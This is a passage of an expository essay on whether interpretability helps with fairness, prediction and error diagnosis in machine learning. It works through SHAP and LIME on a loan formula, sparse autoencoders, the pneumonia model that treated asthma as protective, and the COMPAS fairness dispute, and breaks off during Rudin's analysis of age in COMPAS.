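# Interpretability as a means to fairness, prediction and error diagnosis in machine learning

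## What interpretability is said to make possible

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a machine-learning model produces its outputs. Such a model learns from examples. A bank might supply its past loan applications and a record of who repaid, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the record. A person can read a dozen numbers, but a large neural network has billions, and reading them one at a time reveals little about how the model works. Researchers therefore build models simple enough to read, and compute explanations for models that are not. An explanation is any account of why a model gave an output, such as a formula, a heat map over a photograph, a list of weighted inputs or a sentence. "Explainability" and the abbreviation XAI (explainable AI) usually refer to the same field.

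Much of the case for interpretability rests on trust. But Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that if trust only means confidence that a model performs well, a record of accurate answers should supply it, and "interpretability would serve no purpose". A stronger case has to name something that people can do only with an explanation, or can do better with one than with a good test score.

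### Unfairness, prediction and error

Three claims about interpretability recur. The first is that it lets people detect unfairness, because someone who can see what a model relies on can find out whether it disadvantages a group, perhaps through a proxy (an input that carries indirect information about race or sex). The second is that it lets people predict how a model will behave in new or difficult conditions, when the data it receives in use differ from its training data (a distribution shift). The third is that when a system goes wrong, people can use an explanation to find the fault, report it and repair it.

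Evidence that interpretability helps with fairness, prediction or error diagnosis is not evidence that it helps with the other two. A regulator may learn that a credit model uses home addresses and still not know what the model will do in a recession. Yet the three claims usually appear together. Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, University of York guidance on safety-critical systems, includes all three in a list of nine benefits under the cautious heading "Interpretability may".

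David Leslie's *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) is much less cautious. Leslie wrote it for the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, and it became the UK Government's official guidance for the public sector, according to the Institute's *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024). Leslie argues that people must verify that a system in medicine or transport has properly learned its task, confirm that it will not fail in unfamiliar circumstances, and find hidden sources of bias in it. Without interpretability, he argues, all of this work stays unfinished, and nobody may be able to tell how or why things went wrong. He concludes that understanding systems' logic and inner workings is "a precondition for ensuring their safety and fairness".

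Leslie does not always treat interpretability as a precondition in the guide. For systems that learn by trial and error, Leslie lists greater interpretability as one of four ways to reduce the risk of harmful behaviour, alongside extensive simulation, continuous monitoring, and a mechanism for human override and shutdown.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argued more carefully that explanations are needed when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete. Not all systems need them. Machines sort mail by postal code and warn aircraft of collisions without giving reasons, and people accept this because mistakes have minor consequences or because long study and use have shown that the system works. Incompleteness differs from ordinary uncertainty. Engineers can quantify their uncertainty about a missile's location and calculate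 with it, but they cannot do that with a requirement that no one has managed to write down.

Their examples correspond to the three claims. Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, so testing is never complete. A lender may want a fair model but have a notion of fairness too abstract to encode, or may fail to foresee a particular bias. A clinical system may be optimized to lower cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will keep taking the medicine. In each case, the model can score perfectly on the stated objective and still be wrong by a standard that the objective left out. A person who holds that standard, even vaguely, can check an explanation of the model against it.

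I find the argument persuasive as far as it goes, but it does not reach Leslie's conclusion.

Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves observed that research on fairness and privacy flourished without needing interpretability once people had formalised the criteria. If a problem is fully specified, a model's outputs can be enough to show whether it meets the criteria. Explanation is one of several ways to reveal a gap in an incomplete specification, but a poor explanation may omit the same thing the objective omits.

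### What the word covers

Lipton's main objection was that "interpretability" refers to several different things, so a claim about it has no fixed meaning until someone specifies which one. He distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which people compute after training for a model they cannot read directly.

A model can be transparent in three ways. It may be small enough for a person to work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Its parts may each have a plain meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree covers patients with blood pressure above 150. Or people may understand only the training procedure, and be able to prove that it will settle on a single solution. A formula with thousands of terms is transparent in the third way but too long for a person to work through, so Lipton argued that simple types of model are not always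 easier to understand than neural networks. Even a weight that is easy to read can mislead. For example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

Post-hoc explanations carry a different risk, which is that they can be plausible without being true. Lipton compared them to the explanations of admissions officers who credit "leadership" for decisions that disguise racial or gender discrimination. Rudin and colleagues (2021) complained in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that review articles still failed to distinguish explaining a black box from designing a readable model.

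### Four strengths of claim

Each of the three claims can also be made in a stronger or weaker form. Interpretability might be necessary, so that nobody can secure fairness, for example, without it. It might be sufficient, so that understanding the model is all it takes. It might only help, by making the work faster or more accurate, or it might not help at all. One case in which people found unfairness by counting outcomes is enough to show that interpretability isn't necessary, and one well-understood model that stays unfair shows that it isn't sufficient. Whether it helps is harder to judge, because that requires comparing what people learn with the explanation to what they would have learned from outputs alone. Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly proposed judging explanations by results on a real task, such as more errors found or less discrimination.

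In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell online messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It classified 94% of held-out test messages correctly, but an explanation of one decision showed that the words that counted most included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

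Accuracy on the held-back messages could not reveal the fault, because those messages shared it. Testing on messages from another source might have shown a drop in performance. Deleting the word and running the classifier again would have revealed the cause, but only somebody who already suspected that word would have tried this, and the explanation gave a reason to suspect it.

### One loan application

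A small invented example shows what the main kinds of explanation consist of. Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula and approves anyone who reaches 50:

score = 50 + 4 × (years in present job) − 10 × (missed payments this year) − 6 × (1 for a northern address, 0 for any other)

An applicant with three years in the job, one missed payment and a northern address scores 50 + 12 − 10 − 6 = 46, and the lender refuses the loan. This model is readable by the standard that Weld and Bansal (2018) proposed in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, which is that a person can predict how a change in an input will change the output. Readable models can also use curves instead of straight lines. A generalised additive model has a separate curve for each input, which a person can inspect on a graph, and it adds up the heights of the curves. The pneumonia model that rated asthma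 patients as safer was of this type, with some extra terms for pairs of inputs.

If the formula is secret or too large to read, a feature attribution can still give each input a score for its contribution to one output. The best-known methods are LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, and SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). SHAP takes the difference between the output and the model's average prediction and divides it among the inputs. For a linear formula with independent inputs, each input's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average.

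Say the average applicant has five years in the job and one missed payment, and half of all applicants live in the north. The average score is then 50 + 20 − 10 − 3 = 57. The refused applicant's attributions are:

- years in job: 4 × (3 − 5) = −8
- missed payments: −10 × (1 − 1) = 0
- northern address: −6 × (1 − 0.5) = −3

They add up to −11, which is exactly the gap between 57 and 46.

When inputs interact, the order in which one considers them matters. Imagine a different model that takes off eight points only if an applicant has both a missed payment and a northern address. Starting from an applicant with neither, whichever fact comes second brings the whole loss. SHAP averages over all orders, so each gets −4. The general formula, which Lundberg and Lee took from the theory of cooperative games, is

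φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where M is the number of inputs, f(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in the set S are known, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out input i. Lundberg and Lee proved that, once one has fixed what it means for an input to be missing, no other additive attribution satisfies three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, a missing input must score zero, and an input's score must not fall when a change to the model makes that input matter more.

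LIME makes many variants of one input by deleting words or greying out patches of an image, then runs the model on each. It fits a short list of weighted words or patches to the results, giving the most influence to the variants closest to the original. The list describes the model only near that input. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the model is highly nonlinear even there, there may be no faithful list of this kind.

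A counterfactual test, which changes one thing in the input and runs the model again, is simpler than either. The applicant scores 52 with a different address, 56 with no missed payment, and exactly 50 with one more year in the job. Any of these changes would have secured the loan. The missed payment has the largest effect of the three, yet its attribution was zero. Both results are correct, because the attribution accounts for the applicant's distance from the average applicant, who has also missed a payment, while the counterfactual test finds what would have altered the decision. A reader who takes the attribution as advice on how to get the loan will be misled. The counterfactual test also relies only on the model's outputs and needs no access to its internals.

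### Looking inside a network

Suppose next that the lender gives the job to a language model that reads application letters. As the model processes a letter, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, so that moving the activations along that direction strengthens or weakens the concept. Single numbers are less informative, because one number often responds to several unrelated things. This is probably because the model represents more concepts than it has numbers, using overlapping directions.

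Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried to recover those directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second, smaller network that rebuilds each set of activations from a large dictionary of directions, or features, using as few as it can. Its training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ|cᵢ|

where x is the original list of activations, x̂ is the rebuilt version, each cᵢ is the amount of one feature, and α sets the price of using features.

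For example, a layer might have two activations, (3, 4), and a dictionary of three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three units of the first direction plus four of the second reproduce the activations exactly, for a total of seven units. Five units of the third direction also reproduce them exactly, so the penalty is lower when that single feature is used. If the feature is active mainly on letters that mention missed payments, a researcher may label it "missed payments". The researcher can then subtract the feature and see whether the refusal changes, which is a counterfactual test inside the model.

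A feature's description is a guess until someone tests it. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe features, then measured how well each description predicted the feature's activity on other text. For the first five features in one layer, the scores ranged from −0.11 to 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match. On average the features scored better than the alternatives they tried, though the advantage almost disappeared in the last layer. Their clearest cases were narrow features, such as one that responded mostly to apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowered the probability the model gave to a following "s".

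Changing a model's output does not prove that the researcher has found the model's own mechanism. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which an edit changed the answer through a previously dormant route. They also insist on comparison with simpler methods. On one benchmark for controlling the language a model writes in, a direction computed directly from the activations scored 84.5, while the sparse autoencoder version scored 42.3. The two used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

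### Fairness claims in 175 articles

Claims about fairness have had the closest scrutiny. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, searched for articles from 2016 onwards that linked explanation to fairness. Their search in September 2022 produced 1,003 records, which they filtered to 122. They then followed citations backwards and forwards until they had 175 articles, extracted the individual claims and grouped them into seven types. Explainable AI, according to these claims:

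1. helps achieve fairness, in no specified sense;
2. enables people to report on formal fairness, meaning fairness by a mathematical criterion;
3. enables them to analyse where formal unfairness comes from;
4. enables them to reduce it;
5. informs human judgment of whether a system is fair;
6. makes people perceive a system as fairer;
7. lets people build their own, unformalised notions of fairness into a system.

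Claims of the first type cover most of the range from calling interpretability necessary to calling it merely helpful. Deck and colleagues cite Leslie's "precondition" as a claim of necessity. As a claim of sufficiency, they quote a 2020 article by Arrieta and colleagues that describes explainability as a capacity to "guarantee fairness". Deck and colleagues refute both claims with counterexamples. Anyone who has the decisions and the group memberships can check group fairness (equality between groups in some measured rate) without any explanation. A fully inspectable model can still seem unfair to the people it affects.

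The loan formula illustrates their objection to the second type. Suppose that most members of an ethnic minority live in the north. Ethnicity is not an input, so its attribution is zero for every applicant. A report based on attributions to protected characteristics would therefore show no problem, even though every northern applicant loses six points. So low importance for a protected characteristic does not establish group fairness. High importance does not establish unfairness either, because a model may need the characteristic to correct for a test score that means different things in different groups.

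Deck and colleagues concluded that many of the claims were vague, lacked a moral argument for the kind of fairness they assumed, or exceeded what the methods could do. Developers can also manipulate some methods so that a protected characteristic appears to matter little while the outcomes get worse. The sixth type of claim is troubling even when true, because in some experiments explanations raised people's sense of fairness in scenarios that presented the model as unfair. However, the review examines researchers' claims and does not measure how often explanations succeed. Its conclusions are consistent with particular methods being helpful for particular purposes.

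### Falsifiable, reproducible, predictive

Explanations must be open to refutation if they are to support claims about what a model will do or why it failed. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) called for this in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, and Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed it into a set of standards for different uses in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. An interpretation used to repair a known fault must be falsifiable, so that an intervention can prove it wrong. One used to detect a faulty mechanism behind acceptable outputs must be reproducible across repeated runs and on unfamiliar inputs. One used to anticipate failures that nobody has yet seen must be predictive.

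Lee and colleagues rated four families of methods against these standards, and none met all three. Concept bottleneck models, which route their decisions through concepts specified by experts, passed on falsifiability but failed on prediction. Probing, which trains a small classifier to detect a concept in the activations, passed only on reproducibility. Sparse autoencoders failed on reproducibility and got a "maybe" on the other two. One reason was that a feature for refusing requests, found in chat-formatted text, did not carry over to ordinary web text. Attention maps, which show how much weight a model gives to different parts of its input, failed on all three. These ratings are judgments in a position paper, and a method that falls short of the standards may still help with a particular task.

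Their main example shows why the standards matter for fairness. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which requires a gender, and chooses the masculine "el doctor". Suppose that in the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors, and that researchers find a neuron that produces the masculine form. It might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would be ordinary grammar. Researchers can't tell which from the training data, but they can by testing the neuron on a sentence about a doctor who is a woman.

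## A pneumonia risk model that rated asthma patients as safer

In the mid-1990s, doctors and computer scientists at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tried to reduce the cost of treating pneumonia. The disease had caused more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987, and some of those patients could have recovered safely at home. A model that predicted each patient's risk of death might help doctors decide whom to admit.

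The group had hospital records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia, about 11% of whom died. Each record held 46 facts that a doctor would normally have in the emergency department, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and whether the patient had asthma. The group trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352 (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*). One was a neural network with about 600 weights, and another was a rule learner, a program that searches the data for statements of the form "if these conditions hold, predict this outcome". *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives an example of such a rule, that a patient under 23 with a blood oxygen reading above 47.5 is at low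 risk.

On one of the project's datasets, the program also produced a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Neither of the 1990s papers mentions this rule. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose first author had worked on the original project, describes it. The rule contradicted what doctors knew about asthma, but it was true of the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A hospital that used the rule to decide admissions would have withheld the care that lowered these patients' risk.

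Although the neural network was the most accurate model, the group decided not to use it on patients and chose logistic regression instead. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, much like the loan formula, and converts the total into a probability. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but the group could correct that by changing one weight. They also knew ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without the asthma patients, but Caruana and colleagues write that they worried about what else it might have learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment, which could have led the network to rate pregnancy as protective without anyone noticing.

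The decision sacrificed little predictive performance on these 14,199 patients. Cooper and colleagues compared the death rates among patients whom each model predicted would survive, and the rates for all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. They estimated that a reliable comparison between logistic regression and any of the other models would need at least 27,000 patients, and in some cases more than two million. The neural network had a much larger advantage on another of the project's datasets, where the choice might have been harder.

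### A sum of curves

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same records with a generalised additive model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The left side is the log odds of death, the scale on which the contributions add up, where p is the probability of death. On the right, β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is the curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for two inputs, which a person can view as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no surfaces. The training procedure builds the curves from many small decision trees, then looks for pairs of inputs that account for patterns the curves don't capture. The final model has 46 curves and uses ten of the 1,035 possible pairs, for a total of 56 terms.

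The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing would score 0.5. They also tried the method on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
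| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, no pairs | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The random forest and the boosted trees combine so many decision trees that nobody can follow them, and on the pneumonia data they did slightly worse than the readable additive model. The table doesn't include a neural network, but the conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the additive model matched the best networks from the 1990s.

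The new model had also learned the asthma pattern. It gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as well, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the reason was again that such patients get earlier and more intensive care. The 1990s group had missed both of these patterns, even though their rules were readable. One reason may be the number of rules, since the rule-based models that Cooper and colleagues tested had an average of 204 each. Caruana's slides for a 2017 talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, added a history of heart disease to the conditions that appeared to protect patients.

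Some of the curves were harder to judge. Predicted risk jumped at age 67, perhaps because people had recently retired and changed their health insurance. It jumped again at 86 and fell after 100, where there were few patients. The heart-rate curve was strangely flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. When the researchers checked, they unexpectedly found that no patient had a recorded heart rate in that range, because the database stored both normal and missing readings as zero.

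The model for the larger task had more than 4,000 terms, and the researchers didn't try to go through them all. For each of three patients, they looked at the six terms that added most to the predicted risk. This is a reasonable way to explain a prediction to a doctor, but it could easily miss a term like the asthma one, particularly since a term that wrongly lowers a patient's predicted risk would not be among the six.

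### One patient's score

The patient in the example below is 45 and has pneumonia and asthma. The baseline of −2.20 corresponds to a 10% risk of death, and the published age curve adds −0.27 for patients under 50. The other two values are invented for illustration.

- baseline: −2.20
- age: −0.27
- asthma: −0.30
- all other terms together: −1.40

The total is −4.17, and the predicted risk is 1 / (1 + e^4.17), or 1.5%. Without the asthma term, the total rises to −3.87 and the risk to 2.0%. If doctors redraw the term so that asthma adds 0.30, the total is −3.57 and the risk is 2.7%. A hospital that admits everyone with a predicted risk of 2% or above would send this patient home under the original model but admit the patient after either repair.

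Deleting the term is the more cautious repair, but it treats asthma as irrelevant, even though doctors believe asthma makes untreated pneumonia more dangerous. The records cannot show how much more dangerous, because every patient in them was in hospital, so the +0.30 has to come from medical judgment or other data.

### Editing the curves

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool that lets people make such repairs without writing code. It displays one curve at a time, and the user can drag part of the curve, smooth it, force it to rise steadily or set it to zero. The tool recalculates the model's accuracy after each edit, shows what the affected patients have in common, and keeps a history so users can undo changes.

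A doctor and three researchers used the tool to edit an additive model trained on the pneumonia records. They set the asthma term to zero and flattened the age curve above age 100, where predicted risk had dropped to that of people 30 years younger. The age edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool and produced two new false alarms, which reduced accuracy by 0.0004. The affected patients were disproportionately women, because women tend to live longer.

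Accuracy on test data is a poor guide to whether a repair has worked, because the test patients received the same care as the training patients. Correcting the asthma term should therefore make the model slightly worse at predicting which test patients died. A large drop in accuracy might mean the edit was done badly. Wang and colleagues treated accuracy as secondary for this reason, and planned to monitor another edited model, for sepsis in children, at a large hospital.

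People may also disagree about what counts as a fault. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to edit a model that predicted whether borrowers would repay. The model gave applicants with almost no debt a lower score than applicants with a little more. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because people without debts may have little experience of credit. Two of those five raised the score anyway, one of them because they thought having no debt should not count against an applicant. Another left the curve's overall shape alone, and another wanted to consult finance experts first. One participant worried that people could add any relationship they liked to the model, which the editing tool records but cannot prevent.

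### Why the effect can come back

Caruana advises against the simpler repair of removing asthma from the data and retraining the model, because the model can learn the same pattern from other inputs, where it is harder to find and correct.

The pneumonia data show clearly how this could happen. Cooper and colleagues list a yes-or-no entry for each of ten diseases, including asthma, and a separate count of how many of the ten a patient has. If someone deletes the asthma entry, subtracting the other nine entries from the count recovers it exactly. An additive model can do the same subtraction. Its curve for the count can fall by 0.30 per disease while the curves for the other nine diseases each rise by 0.30. The two changes cancel out for a patient with diabetes, but a patient with asthma still gets −0.30, even though no curve is labelled "asthma". Training pushes the model towards a solution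 of this kind because it fits the recorded deaths better. Other inputs, such as wheezing, are weaker proxies that could carry part of the effect.

In later slides, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) recommends letting the model become as biased as it can, then deleting or editing terms after seeing what it has learned. If asthma stays in the data, its effect appears as a separate, labelled curve that people can find and remove. Caruana applies the same reasoning to race and sex, although the usual instinct is to exclude them from the start.

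Deleting the asthma term may not remove the whole effect of asthma from the model. When inputs overlap, training can divide an effect among several curves and the surfaces for pairs of inputs, and deleting one curve leaves the rest in place. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves describe correlations and that some would change shape if the model were retrained with an input added or removed. It is therefore worth running the edited model on asthma patients to check that their predicted risk has risen.

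### Whether anyone needed to see the rule

The asthma rule was useful only because somebody recognised that it was wrong, which nothing in the model or the data showed. Caruana points out that the unedited model would suit a health insurer forecasting deaths under the care that patients normally receive. It becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care. Doctors could see this because they knew how hospitals treated asthma. They had no such knowledge about the jump at 86, and they would probably have missed a false pattern that agreed with medical opinion.

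The group could also have found the asthma problem without reading any model. Both 1990s papers acknowledge that the data covered only hospital patients. Cooper and colleagues state that they therefore had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption fails for asthma patients. A doctor who had gone through the list of diseases asking which patients survive *because* they are in hospital might well have named asthma patients.

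A counterfactual test would have worked on the neural network itself. Someone could have changed the asthma entry to "no" for test patients with asthma, reduced their disease count by one, and run the network again. If predicted risk went up, the network had learned to associate asthma with lower risk. Caruana and colleagues say the network had "certainly" learned this, but they infer it from the rule and report no such test.

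As with the word "Posting" in the message classifier, somebody would have had to suspect asthma before testing for it. Caruana's slides say that one advantage of a readable model is that its users "don't have to know what to look for in advance". That is right about a single test, but with only 46 inputs the group could have varied each one in turn and shown doctors the results. The doctors would have seen something close to the additive model's curves, and would have needed the same medical knowledge to interpret them. The remaining difference is that the additive model's curves and ten surfaces are the whole model, whereas in a network an input might raise the predicted risk for some patients and lower it for others, and the average would hide both effects. Caruana and colleagues did not compare the two approaches, so we don't know from this case how many more faults doctors would find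 by reading the curves.

Even so, a readable rule drew the group's attention to the problem, and they then changed which model they were willing to use. This is evidence that interpretability helped diagnose the error, though it doesn't show that the error couldn't have been found without it.

### Readable models in high-stakes decisions

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, draws a stronger conclusion in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that attempts to explain black boxes are likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that developers should build models that are interpretable from the start. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) expresses doubt that a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box. It also argues that most people who use machine learning never attempt an interpretable model, so they don't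 know how much accuracy they would lose by using one.

The pneumonia results fit this argument well, since the readable model was at least as accurate as the other models. But the data was a table of inputs that doctors had chosen, each with a plain meaning. Caruana concedes that additive models don't replace neural networks for images or speech. A doctor would learn nothing from a curve for one pixel of an X-ray, although networks that read X-rays can learn patterns just as misleading as the asthma rule.

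For tables of data, recent work mostly supports Rudin on accuracy. The best-known current version of the 2015 model is the explainable boosting machine, from Microsoft Research. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes its accuracy as comparable to random forests and XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree method. *FlagGAM* (2026) surveys several related models, including neural additive models, which use a small neural network to draw each curve. It also proposes a model that builds its curves from rules.

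*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test, comparing a new additive model with about 30 other methods on 300 datasets. The model ranked 11th at predicting quantities and 7th at predicting categories, with settings that were not tuned for each dataset. However, it includes a surface for every pair of inputs. On the pneumonia data that would mean 1,035 surfaces, compared with ten in Caruana and colleagues' model, and few doctors would read them all.

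Dimitriadis and colleagues also examined distribution shift, which bears on the claim that interpretability helps people anticipate failures. They removed a region of the data from training, then tested the additive model and LightGBM, a leading method based on boosted trees, on that region alone. Both lost accuracy, but the additive model lost less on 18 of the 22 datasets they compared. Its typical advantage was about 0.12 in R², the share of variation in the outcome that a model accounts for. They suggest that smooth curves extend more sensibly into gaps in the data, a benefit that would not depend on people inspecting the curves.

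In that experiment, the relationship between inputs and outcome stayed the same in the missing region. The asthma rule would have failed under a different kind of shift, one that changed this relationship. If a hospital had begun sending asthma patients home, more patients with the same inputs would have died, and an additive model would have been as wrong about them as any other model until someone edited the curve.

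## The COMPAS risk score and what outcome counts can show

The Pittsburgh group could read its own models before any hospital used them, but many courts in the United States rely on risk scores that outsiders cannot read because a company owns the formula. The best known is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), sold by Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. Its main score rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, which the company labels low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10). Judges in Broward County, Florida, mainly use the scores to decide whom to release before trial. Courts and parole boards elsewhere also use them.

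The inputs come from criminal records and a long questionnaire, which includes questions about how often the person has moved in the past year and whether a parent ever went to jail. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018) denies critics' frequent claim that the risk score depends on all 137 items, and describes most of them as "needs factors" that play no part in the risk calculation. Outsiders had little means of checking this claim. The American news organisation ProPublica reported in its 2016 article *Machine Bias* that Northpointe had disclosed the basics of the formula, including education and employment, but had refused to share the calculations.

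### Counting errors by race

ProPublica could still test the scores by comparing them with later arrests. It used Florida's open-records laws to obtain the scores of everyone assessed in the county in 2013 and 2014, kept the pretrial scores, and matched them to public criminal records by name and date of birth. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports a matching error rate of 3.75% in a sample of 400 cases. The reporters had two years of information after the score for 7,214 people. They counted anyone with a new arrest in that time as a reoffender, ignoring traffic tickets and some minor violations, and treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

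| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Medium or high score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Medium or high score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value of a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |
| Base rate (share with a new arrest) | 51% | 39% |

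The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest who received a medium or high score. For black defendants it was 805 out of 1,795, almost twice the rate for white defendants. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who received a low score, and it was higher for white defendants.

To calculate these figures, the reporters needed scores, outcomes and each person's race, but not the formula. They could have run the same count on a judge's hunches. This is why Deck and colleagues could reject the claim that explanation is necessary for fairness. However, Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in how ProPublica had assembled its two-year data, so the base rates in particular deserve some caution.

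### Two standards that conflict

equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. The company's case rested on the predictive values. Of the people with medium or high scores, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants went on to have a new arrest, so a judge could read the score in much the same way for both. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel also defended the tool in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* and blamed ProPublica's conclusion on faulty statistics.

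The two sides were using different measures of group fairness. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, sets out four:

- **Calibration:** at each score from 1 to 10, the same share of each group reoffends.
- **Predictive parity:** among everyone above the cut-off, the same share of each group reoffends.
- **Error rate balance:** the groups have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates.
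- **Statistical parity:** the same share of each group scores above the cut-off.

COMPAS roughly satisfied calibration and predictive parity but failed error rate balance. It also failed statistical parity, since 59% of black defendants and 35% of white defendants had medium or high scores. However, Chouldechova considers statistical parity hard to justify when the task is to predict crime.

She then showed that predictive parity and error rate balance conflict whenever base rates differ. Take a group of n defendants with base rate p. The number who will reoffend is np, and the tool flags np(1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. If PPV is the predictive value, then for every reoffender the tool flags, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people who will not reoffend. Multiplying these gives the number of false alarms. Dividing by n(1 − p), the number of people who will not reoffend,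 gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool produces no false positives.

In one hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 500 will reoffend, and in another of the same size, 400 will. The tool flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. In the first group it flags 300 reoffenders and 200 others, so the false positive rate is 200 out of 500, or 40%. In the second it flags 240 reoffenders and 160 others, so the false positive rate is 160 out of 600, or about 27%.

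Suppose the court requires a false positive rate of 27% in both groups, which allows about 133 false alarms in the first. If the tool still finds 300 reoffenders there, 69% of the people it flags will reoffend, and a high score no longer indicates the same risk in both groups. If the predictive value stays at 60%, the tool can flag only 200 reoffenders and misses the other 300, so its false negative rate in that group rises from 40% to 60%.

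The same formula shows roughly how much of ProPublica's gap was unavoidable. If COMPAS had had the same predictive value and false negative rate for white defendants as for black defendants, the difference in base rates would still have produced false positive rates of 27% for white defendants and 45% for black defendants. The actual rate for white defendants was 23%, mainly because COMPAS missed a larger share of white reoffenders.

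An unavoidable gap can still be harmful. Chouldechova considers a simple policy under which people with high scores receive a longer penalty. If the penalty is 12 months longer, then among people in Broward County who would not have reoffended, black defendants would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants.

Publishing the formula would not settle this dispute, because all four quantities in Chouldechova's equation describe outcomes and would stay the same if everyone knew every weight. A defendant who was never going to reoffend has good reason to care about the false positive rate, while a judge needs to know how likely a defendant with a score of 8 is to reoffend. Choosing between these measures is a moral question. Both sides also measured reoffending by arrests. If police arrest black residents more readily for the same conduct, the base rates are wrong,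 and so are the predictive values that Northpointe relied on.

### What drove the scores

ProPublica could not determine from outcome counts why black defendants received higher scores. The formula might have used race or a close proxy for it, or it might have used only age and criminal history, which differed between the groups. ProPublica tried to find out with a logistic regression that estimated the chance of a medium or high score from race, age, sex, prior crimes, the seriousness of the charge and later reoffending. With the other factors held constant, black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score.

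*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) argued that this result was unreliable because ProPublica had made a wrong assumption about how the score depends on age. The company's guide for practitioners presents the score as a weighted sum in which each year of age counts the same. Rudin and colleagues looked at people of each age who had no criminal history before their current arrest. These people should have the lowest possible score for their age, so if the guide were right, their scores would fall along a straight line, but they fell along a curve. Each extra year lowered the underlying score by 0.056 up to about age 33, but by only 0.021 after 50.

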